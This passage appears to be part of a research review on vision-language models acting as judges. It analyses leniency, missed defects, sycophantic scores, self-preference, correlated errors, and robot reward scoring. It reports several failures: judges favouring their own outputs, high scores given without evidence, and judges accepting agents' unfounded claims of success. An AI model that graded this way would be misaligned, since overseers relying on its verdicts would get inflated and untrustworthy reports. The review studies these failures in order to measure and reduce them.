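The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with the justification compared with 23.3% without it. Cai and colleagues therefore separated the judges' ability to tell right from wrong, *d′*, from their reluctance to accept an answer, *c*:

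$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\right]$$

The two *R*s are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. With the average rates above, adding the justification raises *d′* only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The justifications made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

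Withholding explanations would therefore lower a typical judge's scores without making it better at telling good work from bad. But when a system compares scores, a draft with an explanation has an advantage over one without. A pass mark set on unexplained work will also be too low for explained work.

Two of the six commercial models were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when the justification was included. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, although Luna became more lenient on a second dataset. GPT-5.4 followed the general pattern, with its rate falling from 35.4% to 27.1%.

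Persuasive explanations led the judges to reject fewer wrong answers, even on questions the judges could usually answer correctly. On 70 easy questions, the judges were right 93.2% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without explanations and 77% of those that came with persuasive explanations.

Cai and colleagues also replaced the images with blanks for 11 of the judges. This lowered *d′* in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and type of explanation, so the judges were using the pictures. Under the persuasive explanations, prompting judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and having them answer the question first increased it by 13%. But the conservative instruction helped one model by 22.7 percentage points and made another slightly worse.

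### Defects added to finished work

The tests so far concern written answers about pictures. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) also tested judges on generated images. They started with good answers and images made by Gemini models, had the models introduce 40 kinds of alterations, and had people check the results. Of the benchmark's 4,089 altered items, about 3,100 contain a real defect, and the other 992 contain a harmless change, such as a paraphrase or an edit that still fits the prompt.

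The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. A defect counted as missed if a judge scoring items separately gave the altered version the same score as the original, or if a judge comparing the two versions didn't choose the original. The table shows the lowest and highest miss rates among the four judges. "With aspects" means the prompt listed qualities to judge separately, such as accuracy and completeness.

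| Format | Text: defects missed | Text: harmless changes that affected the verdict | Images: defects missed | Images: harmless changes that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, plain prompt | 32–44% | 50–57% | 46–55% | 32–45% |
| Scoring, with aspects | 25–33% | 58–74% | 33–47% | 40–57% |
| Comparison, plain prompt | 13–23% | 82–87% | 32–36% | 65–80% |
| Comparison, with aspects | 12–16% | 78–88% | 18–26% | 81–89% |

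The judges did worse on images than on text. They caught more defects when comparing versions, so Khan and colleagues recommend comparison with listed aspects. But this format also made judges prefer one version when both were equally good, much as the judges of cultural values did when people saw no difference. That does little harm when a system is choosing between two drafts, though a system that keeps revising until the new draft no longer wins could run for a long time without improving anything.

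The scoring results are weaker than the miss rates suggest, because the team counted any change in score as a detection. With the plain prompt, Gemini's image scores changed after 53.8% of the real defects but also after 45.3% of the harmless edits. Many of the apparent detections may therefore be reactions to any change in the image rather than to the defect.

In generated images, judges most often missed violations of physics or common sense, such as a shadow pointing toward the light. They were best at noticing incoherent scenes, such as a cartoon with photorealistic people in it. In written answers scored separately, the hardest defects to catch were small factual mismatches with the picture and changes to its meaning or cultural context. One altered answer described strawberries as raspberries, and another described the rainbow sprinkles on cupcakes as chocolate. More reasoning did not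 reliably help, and for image scores a medium setting worked better than a high one.

Khan and colleagues also checked whether the judges had noticed defects without lowering their scores. A second model checked the Gemini judge's written reasons for any mention of an error. Some reasons did mention one, more often with scoring than with comparison. The paper's conclusion describes this as happening often, but counting those cases as detections improved the results only marginally. Apparently, the written reasons didn't mention most of the missed defects either.

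### High scores with little cited evidence

In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) used written reasons on a much larger scale. They generated portraits for 173,810 descriptions of fantasy characters and had six small open models score each match from 0 to 100 with a short explanation. A program extracted phrases such as "long silver hair" from each description and looked for them in the model's explanation. It gave distinctive phrases more weight and recorded whether the model described each feature as present or missing.

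The resulting measure, the Bluffing Coefficient, is

$$B = \frac{\text{score}}{100} - R^{+} + R^{-}$$

where $R^{+}$ is the weighted share of the description that the reasons mention as present and $R^{-}$ is the share that they mention as missing. For instance, a score of 85 with reasons that confirm a quarter of the description and dispute none of it gives 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. The team labelled a verdict sycophantic, meaning unjustifiably favourable, if the score was at least 70 and $R^{+}$ was below 0.30.

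By this rule, the share of sycophantic verdicts ranged from 6.0% for LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion parameters) to 22.3% for LFM2-VL (450 million). Larger models tended to have lower rates, with a correlation of −0.96 between the rate and the logarithm of model size.

However, the program compares the reasons only with the description, not with the portrait. A model could copy "long silver hair" from the description without using the image and get credit for evidence. A model that did use the image could fail the test because its explanation had to be under 40 words, while the descriptions average 150 to 250. The rate also depends on how high a model's scores are overall. MiniCPM-V cited the least evidence of the six but had the second-lowest rate, probably because its average score was only 56 and few of its verdicts reached 70.

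The human check doesn't settle whether the judge is scoring the picture or the text around it. Two experts reviewed 10,000 verdicts and agreed with each other 92% of the time, but they worked from the description, score and reasons. They could confirm that the reasons cited didn't support a score, but not that the score was wrong for the picture.

A few of the portraits give clearer evidence. One description called for a 12-foot figure in flowing garments decorated with natural elements, but the image showed a person in modern formal clothes. Qwen2-VL gave it 100 and LFM2-VL gave it 95, while three other models gave it 0. Shah and colleagues picked these portraits because the models' scores disagreed, so the cases are extreme.

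The correlation with size can't be used to predict how large models behave, because it rests on one kind of picture and on six models from six developers, which differ in training as well as size. The two models with seven billion parameters had rates of 10.5% and 6.0%, so size alone does not determine the result. The frontier models tested by Khan and colleagues were far larger and still missed many defects.

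### Why a judge misses a defect

When a score doesn't reflect a defect, the model may have been unable to make out the defect, may have detected it but left it out of the score, or may never have checked that part of the picture. The remedies differ, so a developer needs to know which cause is responsible.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to measure whether judges score the picture or the text around it. They gave judges a correct answer and a copy with one visual claim changed, such as a colour or a count. When a judge failed to prefer the correct answer, they asked it a direct question about the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 30.5% of pairs. It then answered the direct question incorrectly on 14.0% of all pairs and correctly on 16.4%. For Flex-Judge, a model of similar size trained for judging, these last two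 figures were 9.4% and 14.1%.

More than half of the errors therefore came from judges that could read the picture correctly. Park and colleagues attribute these errors to judges relying more on the answer's text than on their own reading of the picture. But a direct question tells the judge what to check, so a correct reply doesn't show that the judge checked it while scoring. The written reasons that Khan and colleagues studied suggest that it often didn't, although those reasons came from a much stronger model.

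A model may misjudge its own work because it fails to see the defect. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests frontier models on interactive visual puzzles, misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of failures. One model straightened a crooked photograph, checked it, judged it level, and submitted it still 3° off. Asking such a model to look again is unlikely to help, because misreading caused most of the failures even on tasks where the model could see the result of each action. A closer view or a model with better vision is more likely to help. For a defect like tilt, ordinary software can measure the angle.

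A judge may describe a flaw and still give full marks, or apply a criterion too loosely. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, found that its judge would pass a criterion after finding one example that met it. If the prompt asked for three glass pigs, such a judge could approve an image in which only one pig is glass. The remedy is to have the judge give a separate verdict for each object and requirement, and have software calculate the total.

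Training can also help. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on about 3,000 sets of three answers: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with errors in both vision and reasoning. The closer the model came to ranking them in that order, the higher its reward. Errors on pairs where the model could answer the direct question fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, and the other errors fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. The test used the same kind of artificial alteration as the training, so the improvement may be smaller on natural mistakes.

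A judge that isn't looking at the picture needs a procedure that makes it do so before it decides from the text. BIRCH does this by checking every claim in the candidates. *MJ1* (2026) has the judge describe the images, split each response into separate claims, mark each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the description, and then apply the criteria and give a score. The description comes first because a model's attention to the image weakens as it writes a long judgment. The method still depends on that description, since a defect it leaves out cannot contradict any claim.

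A developer can test for this failure without human ratings by giving the judge the same text with a picture of something else. If the score stays high, it is coming from the text. A lower score means the judge is using the picture at least a little, but it could still miss a small defect in the correct picture.

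## Does a model grade its own work too generously?

Even a judge that uses the picture may grade some models' work more generously than others'. When a model grades its own work, any generosity toward itself raises its score.

A model may score its own work highly because it is biased toward that work, because the work is better, or because it scores all work leniently. Self-preference is how much higher a judge scores its own work than the work's quality and the judge's general leniency would explain.

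### Subtracting quality and leniency

Suppose two models, A and B, each make a set of images, and both models score both sets out of 100.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Maker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images by A | 82 | 70 | 76 |
| Images by B | 66 | 62 | 64 |
| Judge's average | 74 | 66 | 70 |

A scores its own images 16 points above B's, which looks like bias. But B also scores A's images higher than its own, so A's are probably better. A is also the more lenient judge, by 8 points on average. To allow for both, take a score, subtract the maker's average and the judge's average, and add back the overall average, which the two subtractions remove once too often:

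$$\text{residual} = \text{score} - \text{maker's average} - \text{judge's average} + \text{overall average}$$

A's residual for its own images is 82 − 76 − 74 + 70 = +2, and B's is 62 − 64 − 66 + 70 = +2. By this measure, B favours its own images even though it gives them the lowest score in the table, because a judge as strict as B should give images as weak as B's only 60.

With two models, the two self-residuals are always equal, so the table can't show which model is responsible. The scores could be identical whether A alone added 8 points to its own images or each model added 4 to its own. Distinguishing these cases requires more models.

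Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, applied the same subtraction to eleven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered 300 questions about photographs shown in 16 ways, such as whole or cut into layers. Every model then marked every answer right or wrong against a reference answer, which gave 1.74 million verdicts.

All eleven models favoured themselves, with an average residual of 2.6 percentage points. The residual was largest for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest and weakest model, at 12.9 points, and smallest for Ministral-3-8B, at 0.5 points. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average would be about 1.6 points. The residuals slightly understate the effect, because each model's score for itself is part of the averages that the method subtracts. If the models don't favour one another, the average effect is about 2.9 points.

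Differences in leniency between judges affected scores far more than self-preference usually did. The strictest judge marked 40.4% of all answers correct and the most lenient marked 72.0%, while the average scores of the models being judged ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%. The choice of judge therefore changed a score about as much as the choice of model being judged. A developer who sets a pass mark for a self-assessing system should probably worry about leniency first.

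These judges also graded against a reference answer, which a system with no external reward doesn't have. Self-preference may be larger without a reference answer, but Teja and colleagues didn't test this.

### Twelve models scoring captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied image captions, which have no single right answer. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human captions for reference and once without, producing 1.29 million scores.

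Their method, Philautia-Eval, takes its name from the Greek word for self-love. It starts with a table of the average score that each judge gave each maker, and then adjusts the table in two steps:

1. For each judge, subtract its average score and divide by the spread of its scores. This removes differences in leniency and in how much of the scale the judges use.
2. For each maker, do the same across the twelve judges. This removes differences in quality, as the judges see it.

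A model's philautia score is its result when it judges itself. A score of 1 means the model rated its own captions one standard deviation above their average rating from the twelve judges. All twelve scores were positive, both with and without reference captions. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | With reference captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
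| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

Giving the judge human captions as references had no consistent effect on its bias toward its own output. The bias fell for GPT-4o and rose for Gemini.

The signs of the scores in this table are more informative than their sizes. The second step divides by how much the judges disagree about a maker, so a philautia score doesn't measure how many points a model adds to its own work. If the eleven other judges agreed exactly about a maker and that maker rated itself higher, its score would be 3.32 however large the difference was. InternVL's 3.02 therefore shows that it was nearly alone in rating its captions so highly, but the difference in points could still be small.

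A single unusual judge can also distort the result. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that it widened the spread of ratings and shrank Qwen's philautia score. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen's score with references rose from 0.49 to 0.93. They had no human ratings of these captions, so "quality" here means the average rating from twelve models.

Some models favoured related models. Four of the twelve models use language models from the Qwen series, and 9 of the 12 adjusted scores they gave each other were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models in its line, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, by 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations.

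Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared parts and training data are responsible. LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector, which passes image information to the language model, and both LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision reuse some of the earlier training data. The researchers also suggest that a judge gives higher scores to text it assigns a high probability, which would include its own. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them, for instance by retraining a model with a different connector. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other strongly. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-4o, so outsiders can't check what the two have in common.

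### Favouritism or a shared blind spot?

In one example, Gemini wrote a caption that described some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave this caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it 100. If Gemini mistook the wood for beehives when it wrote the caption, it could easily make the same mistake when judging it, so the high score isn't necessarily favouritism.

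A judge can give its own work higher scores without favoring it. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right, and one of them judges both sets. It accepts every correct answer, and it accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake when it looks again. It repeats 80% of its own mistakes but makes only 30% of the other model's, so it accepts 60 + 32 = 92 of its own answers and 60 + 12 = 72 of the other model's. Subtracting one score from the other would count this difference as self-preference, although the judge applied the same rule to both sets.

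*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents strong evidence of such blind spots. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then checked their own answers in a fresh session and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. The researchers next gave each model wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written each one. Because every answer was wrong, differences in correctness could not explain any preference.

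All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after the team adjusted for lenient judges and for errors that every judge accepted. The odds of acceptance, meaning the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

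Jin and colleagues then had the models answer the questions again without seeing the first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. A judge that solved the problem again and compared answers would therefore accept most of its own errors even if it had no favouritism, which would be enough to explain the 71.0%.

Medical images are a hard case. Models accepted wrong answers at a rate 22 to 34 percentage points lower on samples of general-purpose questions. But frontier models also have blind spots, including when they grade other models' work. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 missed many of the defects in Khan and colleagues' test, where Gemini models had made all the answers and images.

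A different comparison comes closer to isolating favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested text models on questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and measured how often the judge voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with another model's, also worse than the competitor's, and measured the vote again. A judge that is merely confused by a hard question should vote for the two worse answers equally often.

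On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had earlier subtracted other models' verdicts as a measure of quality, but that does not correct for the judge's confusion on hard questions.

Models vary widely around the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for inferior summaries by others.

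Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. A shared blind spot should affect both versions equally, so any remaining preference must come from something else, such as wording. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that some models do favour their own text.

The small remaining effect here and the large effect in the medical study do not necessarily conflict. The text judges saw a better answer beside their own, while the medical judges saw one answer and had to accept or reject it. A model is probably more likely to miss its own mistakes when it has no better answer to compare with.

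Hiding which model made the work may reduce favouritism, but it won't help the judge detect defects it would otherwise miss. The same failure can also affect several decisions, as in ManimAgent, where one VLM both reviews the animations and decides what enters the system's memory.

### Why a relative may not be a second opinion

Using a different model as the judge helps with a model's blind spots only if the judge makes different mistakes, which is less likely if both models come from the same family. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how much mistakes overlapped among 17 VLMs from eight families on 20,001 questions about photographs. The question-by-question correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

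A short calculation shows what this means for a judge. If two models each get a share *p* of the questions wrong and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then the chance that the second is wrong where the first is wrong is

$$p + r(1-p)$$

The 17 models were wrong about 20% of the time. If a judge's errors were independent of the maker's, it would be wrong on about 20% of the questions the maker got wrong. By this formula, a judge from the same family would be wrong on about 74% of them, and one from another family on about 62%.

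Using a judge from a different model family therefore helps, but less than one might hope. The estimate is rough, since two models can fail on the same question in different ways, and a judge may reject an answer even if it couldn't have produced a better one. Ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys also make errors look more alike than they are.

The same problem appears when text models act as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's own answers to mark the others. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges shared so many errors that together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Errors overlapped more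 among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies.

An outside judge can still be useful. In *When to Rethink* (2026), InternVL3 models checked answers by Qwen2.5-VL and sent the doubtful ones back for another attempt. This improved accuracy on three benchmarks, and stronger judges helped more. The experiment had no judge from the Qwen family, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using a judge from a different family.

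### Checking with narrower questions and with tools

A model can catch some of its own mistakes if it checks its work differently from how it produced it. When a VLM writes a caption, it may mention a clock only because similar rooms usually have one. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that invented a clock in this way but answered "No" when asked directly whether the image contained one. Deleting the invented objects that the model said were absent cut the share of captions with an invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%.

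This result shows that the model can detect some of the objects it invented, but not how well it distinguishes them from real ones. The test asked only about invented objects, so a model that answered "No" to every question would have scored perfectly.

Self-checking works less well when a model chooses among its own complete answers. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) found that VLMs trained by reinforcement learning gained less from picking the answer they judged best than from taking the most common answer across several attempts.

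*Agent0-VL* makes a stronger case for self-assessment because its model can use tools when it grades its own work. The model alternates between two roles. As the solver, it works through a problem in steps and can run Python code or enlarge part of an image. As the verifier, it gives each step a score from −1 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short criticism, and it can use the same tools to check facts. In a geometry problem, for example, it can recalculate a length rather than judge whether the solver's figure is plausible.

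The reward for each step is, in simplified form,

$$\text{reward} = \text{tool result} + \text{score} \times \text{confidence} - \text{penalties}$$

If the verifier's confidence in a step falls below 0.7, the model repairs the step. Penalties discourage unnecessary repairs and keep the two roles from diverging. Training then favours solutions with a higher total reward than other attempts at the same problem.

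This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 58.3 to 65.6. On a slightly different set of eight, the average rose from 57.3 to 60.5, 63.6 and then 65.5 over three rounds of training. These benchmarks have answer keys, so the gains are independent evidence that the model's answers improved.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from self-assessment. The model first trained on about 200,000 worked examples that GPT-5 and a much larger Qwen model helped write. It then went through two rounds of reinforcement learning with external signals of correctness before it started rewarding itself, so "zero external reward" describes only the last stage of its training.

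The paper's comparisons don't isolate that stage. The model averaged 51.8 on mathematics with the worked examples alone and 59.4 after all the training, but the difference seems to include the effect of the externally rewarded rounds. Removing the tools lowered the mathematics score to 53.1, which suggests they were important, but both the solver and the verifier lost them.

Some of the reinforcement learning problems came from four of the seven benchmarks later used for testing. This overlap probably doesn't explain the gains, since the average improvement was about 7.0 points on those four and 7.5 on the other three.

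A more direct test of the verifier's scores had it pick what it judged the best of eight solutions written by other models, then checked its choices against answer keys. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the average score rose from 64.4 to 69.1. The verifier also chose better than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. Its scores therefore contain information about quality, although the paper doesn't compare it with taking the most common of the eight answers, a simpler method that did better in *Aha Moment Revisited*.

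None of these experiments measured self-preference. *Agent0-VL* does not report how often the verifier approved its own wrong steps, or whether it graded other models' work more strictly. The tools also suit problems that code can settle, such as finding the volume of a cone, but the verifier would have to rely on its own judgment to assess whether a sandstone palace looks good.

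## Can a model tell a finished task from a failed one?

Whether a robot has put a banana in a bowl is a matter of fact, unlike whether a palace looks good. A model judging such a task gives either a pass-or-fail verdict or a progress score, usually from 0 (nothing done) to 1 (task complete). In an experiment, researchers can compare the score with what happened, but outside the laboratory no sensor reports whether a shirt is folded.

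### Rewards from a one-sentence description

In an early demonstration, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot with rewards from CLIP. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trained the model for this job. CLIP is an older kind of model that doesn't write answers. It converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, or vectors, which point in similar directions if the sentence fits the image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

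$$R = \frac{\mathbf{t} \cdot \mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{t}\| \, \|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

Here **t** is the vector for a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and **s** is the vector for the current picture of the robot.

The robot learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. One of the authors judged 100 attempts at each of these five and rated every attempt a success. The robot put its hands on its hips successfully 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The team suspects that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

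The method also depended heavily on the size of the CLIP model and on how the scene was rendered. The robot's success rate at kneeling was 0% with the three smaller CLIP models. With the largest, it was 36% in the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the camera angle was also improved.

CLIP scored one picture at a time. One picture is enough to judge a pose, but not whether a robot pressed a key on a keyboard, because the last frame can look almost the same either way. Current VLMs can take in a whole video and explain their scores, but they have a different weakness.

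### When the instruction suggests the answer

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for a reward at each moment for *unfolding* the shirt. The robot was doing the opposite of the task, so it deserved no reward. The model instead wrote a short program that gave more reward the more the picture changed from one frame to the next, so a robot that waved its arms over the shirt would have scored well.

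The team calls this confirmation bias. The prompt implied that the robot was carrying out the instruction, and the model accepted this without checking.

The shirt is a single example, but larger studies have found similar leniency toward AI agents that operate websites and desktop software. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) had twelve models judge about 1,300 runs by such agents and used the benchmarks' own scripts to determine which runs had succeeded. Depending on the model and its settings, the judges accepted 80% to 96% of the successful runs but caught only 34% to 78% of the failures, with GPT-5 catching the most.

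Newer models make fewer mistakes, but most are still failed tasks judged as finished. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 computer-use runs that people had labelled. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. Together, the models wrongly accepted three runs for every one they wrongly rejected.

On 284 hard runs, most of which human annotators had disagreed about, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time. Always answering "fail" would have been about as accurate, because about 70% of these runs were failures. But Claude's answers did depend on the evidence, since it correctly identified about 70% of both the successes and the failures. Qwen3-VL-30B, a much smaller model, identified only 1.5% of the failures.

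The judges in this study received the last five screenshots and the agent's written record of its thoughts and actions. Removing the written record changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Selecting different screenshots changed 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness did. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's account, so they can mark a failed run as successful if it ends with a claim of success.

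This is plausible, and many of the hard failures ended with such a claim. But removing the written record lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, so the text was useful evidence too. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the list of actions, because removing only the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

### Describing the video before judging it

Memmel and colleagues' remedy, Describe and Assess (D&A), prevents the model from knowing the task while it describes what the robot did. It needs no extra training and has four steps:

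1. List the objects. The model sees the video and the instruction and lists the things in the scene, including those that have nothing to do with the task.
2. Describe the video. In a separate session, the model gets the frames and the list but not the instruction. It describes each frame, and the prompt warns that the robot may do things that make no sense.
3. State what success would look like. In another session, the model gets the instruction and the descriptions but not the video. It describes the scene as it would be if the task were complete.
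4. Score the frames. In the same reply, the model gives each frame a percentage for how close it is to that final state. The percentage can fall as well as rise.

In one video, the robot had to turn on a light bulb. According to the descriptions, one gripper touched the switch, the other touched the bulb, and both arms withdrew while the bulb stayed dark. The score rose to 30% while the first gripper was at the switch and ended at 0%.

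The list of objects guides how much detail the model includes in its description. If the instruction names a book by its title, a description that mentions only "a book with an orange spine" may be useless for scoring. But the model that writes the list has read the instruction, so the list could still hint at the task.

To test the problem from the shirt example more widely, the team also paired videos with instructions for other tasks. D&A consistently scored these mismatched pairs as showing no progress. Reward models trained on robot data also distinguished them from correct pairs, but the other zero-shot methods did not.

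### Fifty-four robot videos

Memmel and colleagues filmed a two-armed robot attempting 14 tasks, such as building a tower of five blocks and measuring exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. The resulting benchmark has 54 videos, 27 of successes and 27 of failures, with ten wordings of each instruction. The table gives Kendall's tau for each method's final scores, where a perfect order gets 1 and a random order gets about 0.

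| Method | Trained on robot data? | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | no | 0.79 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | no | 0.67 |
| Robometer | yes | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly | no | about 0.44 |
| RoboReward | yes | 0.43 |
| GVL | no | 0.27 |
| TOPReward | no | 0.24 |

GVL shuffles a video's frames and has the model estimate the progress in each. TOPReward uses the probability a model gives to the word "True" when it is asked whether the video matches the instruction. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.67 means about 84% of pairs are in the right order, compared with about 62% for a tau of 0.24.

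Prompting Gemini directly worked better than either GVL or TOPReward, the specialised zero-shot methods. The 0.23 gain over direct prompting is therefore the best measure of how much D&A's procedure helps. The larger gap to GVL and TOPReward overstates the benefit, and TOPReward also ran on a smaller model.

As with still images, scores that put results in the right order don't necessarily provide a usable pass mark. In one coffee video, the robot stopped pouring at 14.8 of the required 16 grams. D&A correctly identified this as a failure in its written analysis, but its progress score reached 92%, close to the share of the required amount that the robot had poured. A system that accepted any run above 90% would have accepted this one. For a task with an exact requirement, the system needs a separate check of whether the robot met it.

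### What each step contributes

The team measured how much each step contributes by running Gemini 3.7 Flash on RBM-EVAL-OOD, another collection of robot videos in which each attempt is labeled optimal, suboptimal or failed. The results are again given as Kendall's tau.

| How the model handles the video | Without stating what success looks like | With this step |
|---|---|---|
| Scores it directly, knowing the instruction | 0.486 | 0.561 |
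| Describes it first, without the instruction | 0.343 | 0.457 |
| Describes it first, with a list of objects | 0.546 | 0.626 |

Separating description from assessment, with no other change, made the scores worse. A model that wasn't told the task left out relevant objects or described them too vaguely to identify, and the scoring step couldn't recover these details because it had no video. With the list of objects added, the separated method improved on direct scoring by about 0.06.

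Stating what success would look like raised tau by 0.075 even when the model scored the video directly. This is more than half of the full method's gain of 0.14 and requires only a change to the prompt. The paper's text gives larger gains, 0.18 for this step and 0.26 for the full method, but these don't match its table.

The smaller differences are uncertain. In the team's runs of D&A with other Gemini models, tau changed by up to 0.09 when only the amount of reasoning varied.

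Separate evidence supports stating the goal first. In Andrade and colleagues' method, the model sees the task and the opening screenshot and writes down what a good run should involve before it sees and judges the run. This raised the share of failures that each tested model caught, from 40% to 65% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 78% to 87% for GPT-5. Most models also rejected slightly more of the successful runs.

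Agents succeeded more often when the stricter two-step judge supervised them. On web tasks, the agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with an ordinary judge, and 54% with the two-step judge. On a simulated robot task that involved hanging up a tool, the success rate fell from 24% without a judge to 16% with the more lenient ordinary judge, but rose to 32% with the two-step judge.

### Training a robot on the scores

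A more demanding test is whether a robot improves when it learns from the scores. Memmel and colleagues instructed a robot arm in a kitchen to "put the fruit in the bowl". The robot kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of training on D&A's scores, it succeeded 100% of the time. When it was trained on scores from TOPReward, which gave high scores for both objects, it succeeded 5% of the time.

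These percentages are based on what the robot did, so the measured improvement doesn't depend on the judge's assessment. But the result comes from one task, and picking up the wrong object is an easy mistake to describe. The team acknowledges that precise distances and spatial relationships are harder to describe, which limits what the scores can capture.

D&A can also explain a failure and suggest a correction. The team tested this with a simulated robot whose planner could make up to 25 attempts. The planner solved 40.6% of cases with a record of its earlier plans and whether each had worked, and 51.4% when it also received D&A's feedback. The planner had a true success signal in both conditions, so the result is evidence that the feedback helps, but not that the system could work without an external reward.

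Stronger models improve the scores further. On RBM-EVAL-OOD, D&A reached 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 0.648 for Robometer, the best model trained on robot data. But Gemini 4 Argon did about as well on this benchmark when asked directly. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained it on the benchmark's data, because D&A still helped it considerably on their own videos.

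On a third benchmark, where the judge scores attempts from 1 to 5, D&A with GPT-6 Astra had an average error of 0.63 points. The older GPT-5.5 had the same error when asked directly with a high reasoning setting. A developer with a frontier model should therefore compare D&A with a simple prompt before paying for the full procedure. With four Gemini models, D&A took 24 to 58 seconds and cost 1.5 to 6 cents per video.

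### The same actions with a different outcome

A judge may notice that a robot has picked up an ice cream cone but miss a small detail that makes an otherwise identical attempt fail. GridWM-Judge, the benchmark in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, tests whether judges catch such details in simple grid worlds where a character has to handle objects, open doors and avoid hazards. Software finds a series of actions that completes the task, then changes a detail of the world and replays the same actions, which now fail.

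The judge sees each run as a series of pictures and decides whether it succeeded. A pair counts as right only if the judge accepts the success and rejects the matching failure, so flipping a coin for each run would get 25% of pairs right. On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 got 32.2% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 8.8%.

Claude was too strict, rather than too lenient, in a smaller version of the test. It rejected 92% of the failures but also 75% of the successes. Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict can evidently depend on the task, and correcting for leniency would have made Claude's judgments worse here.

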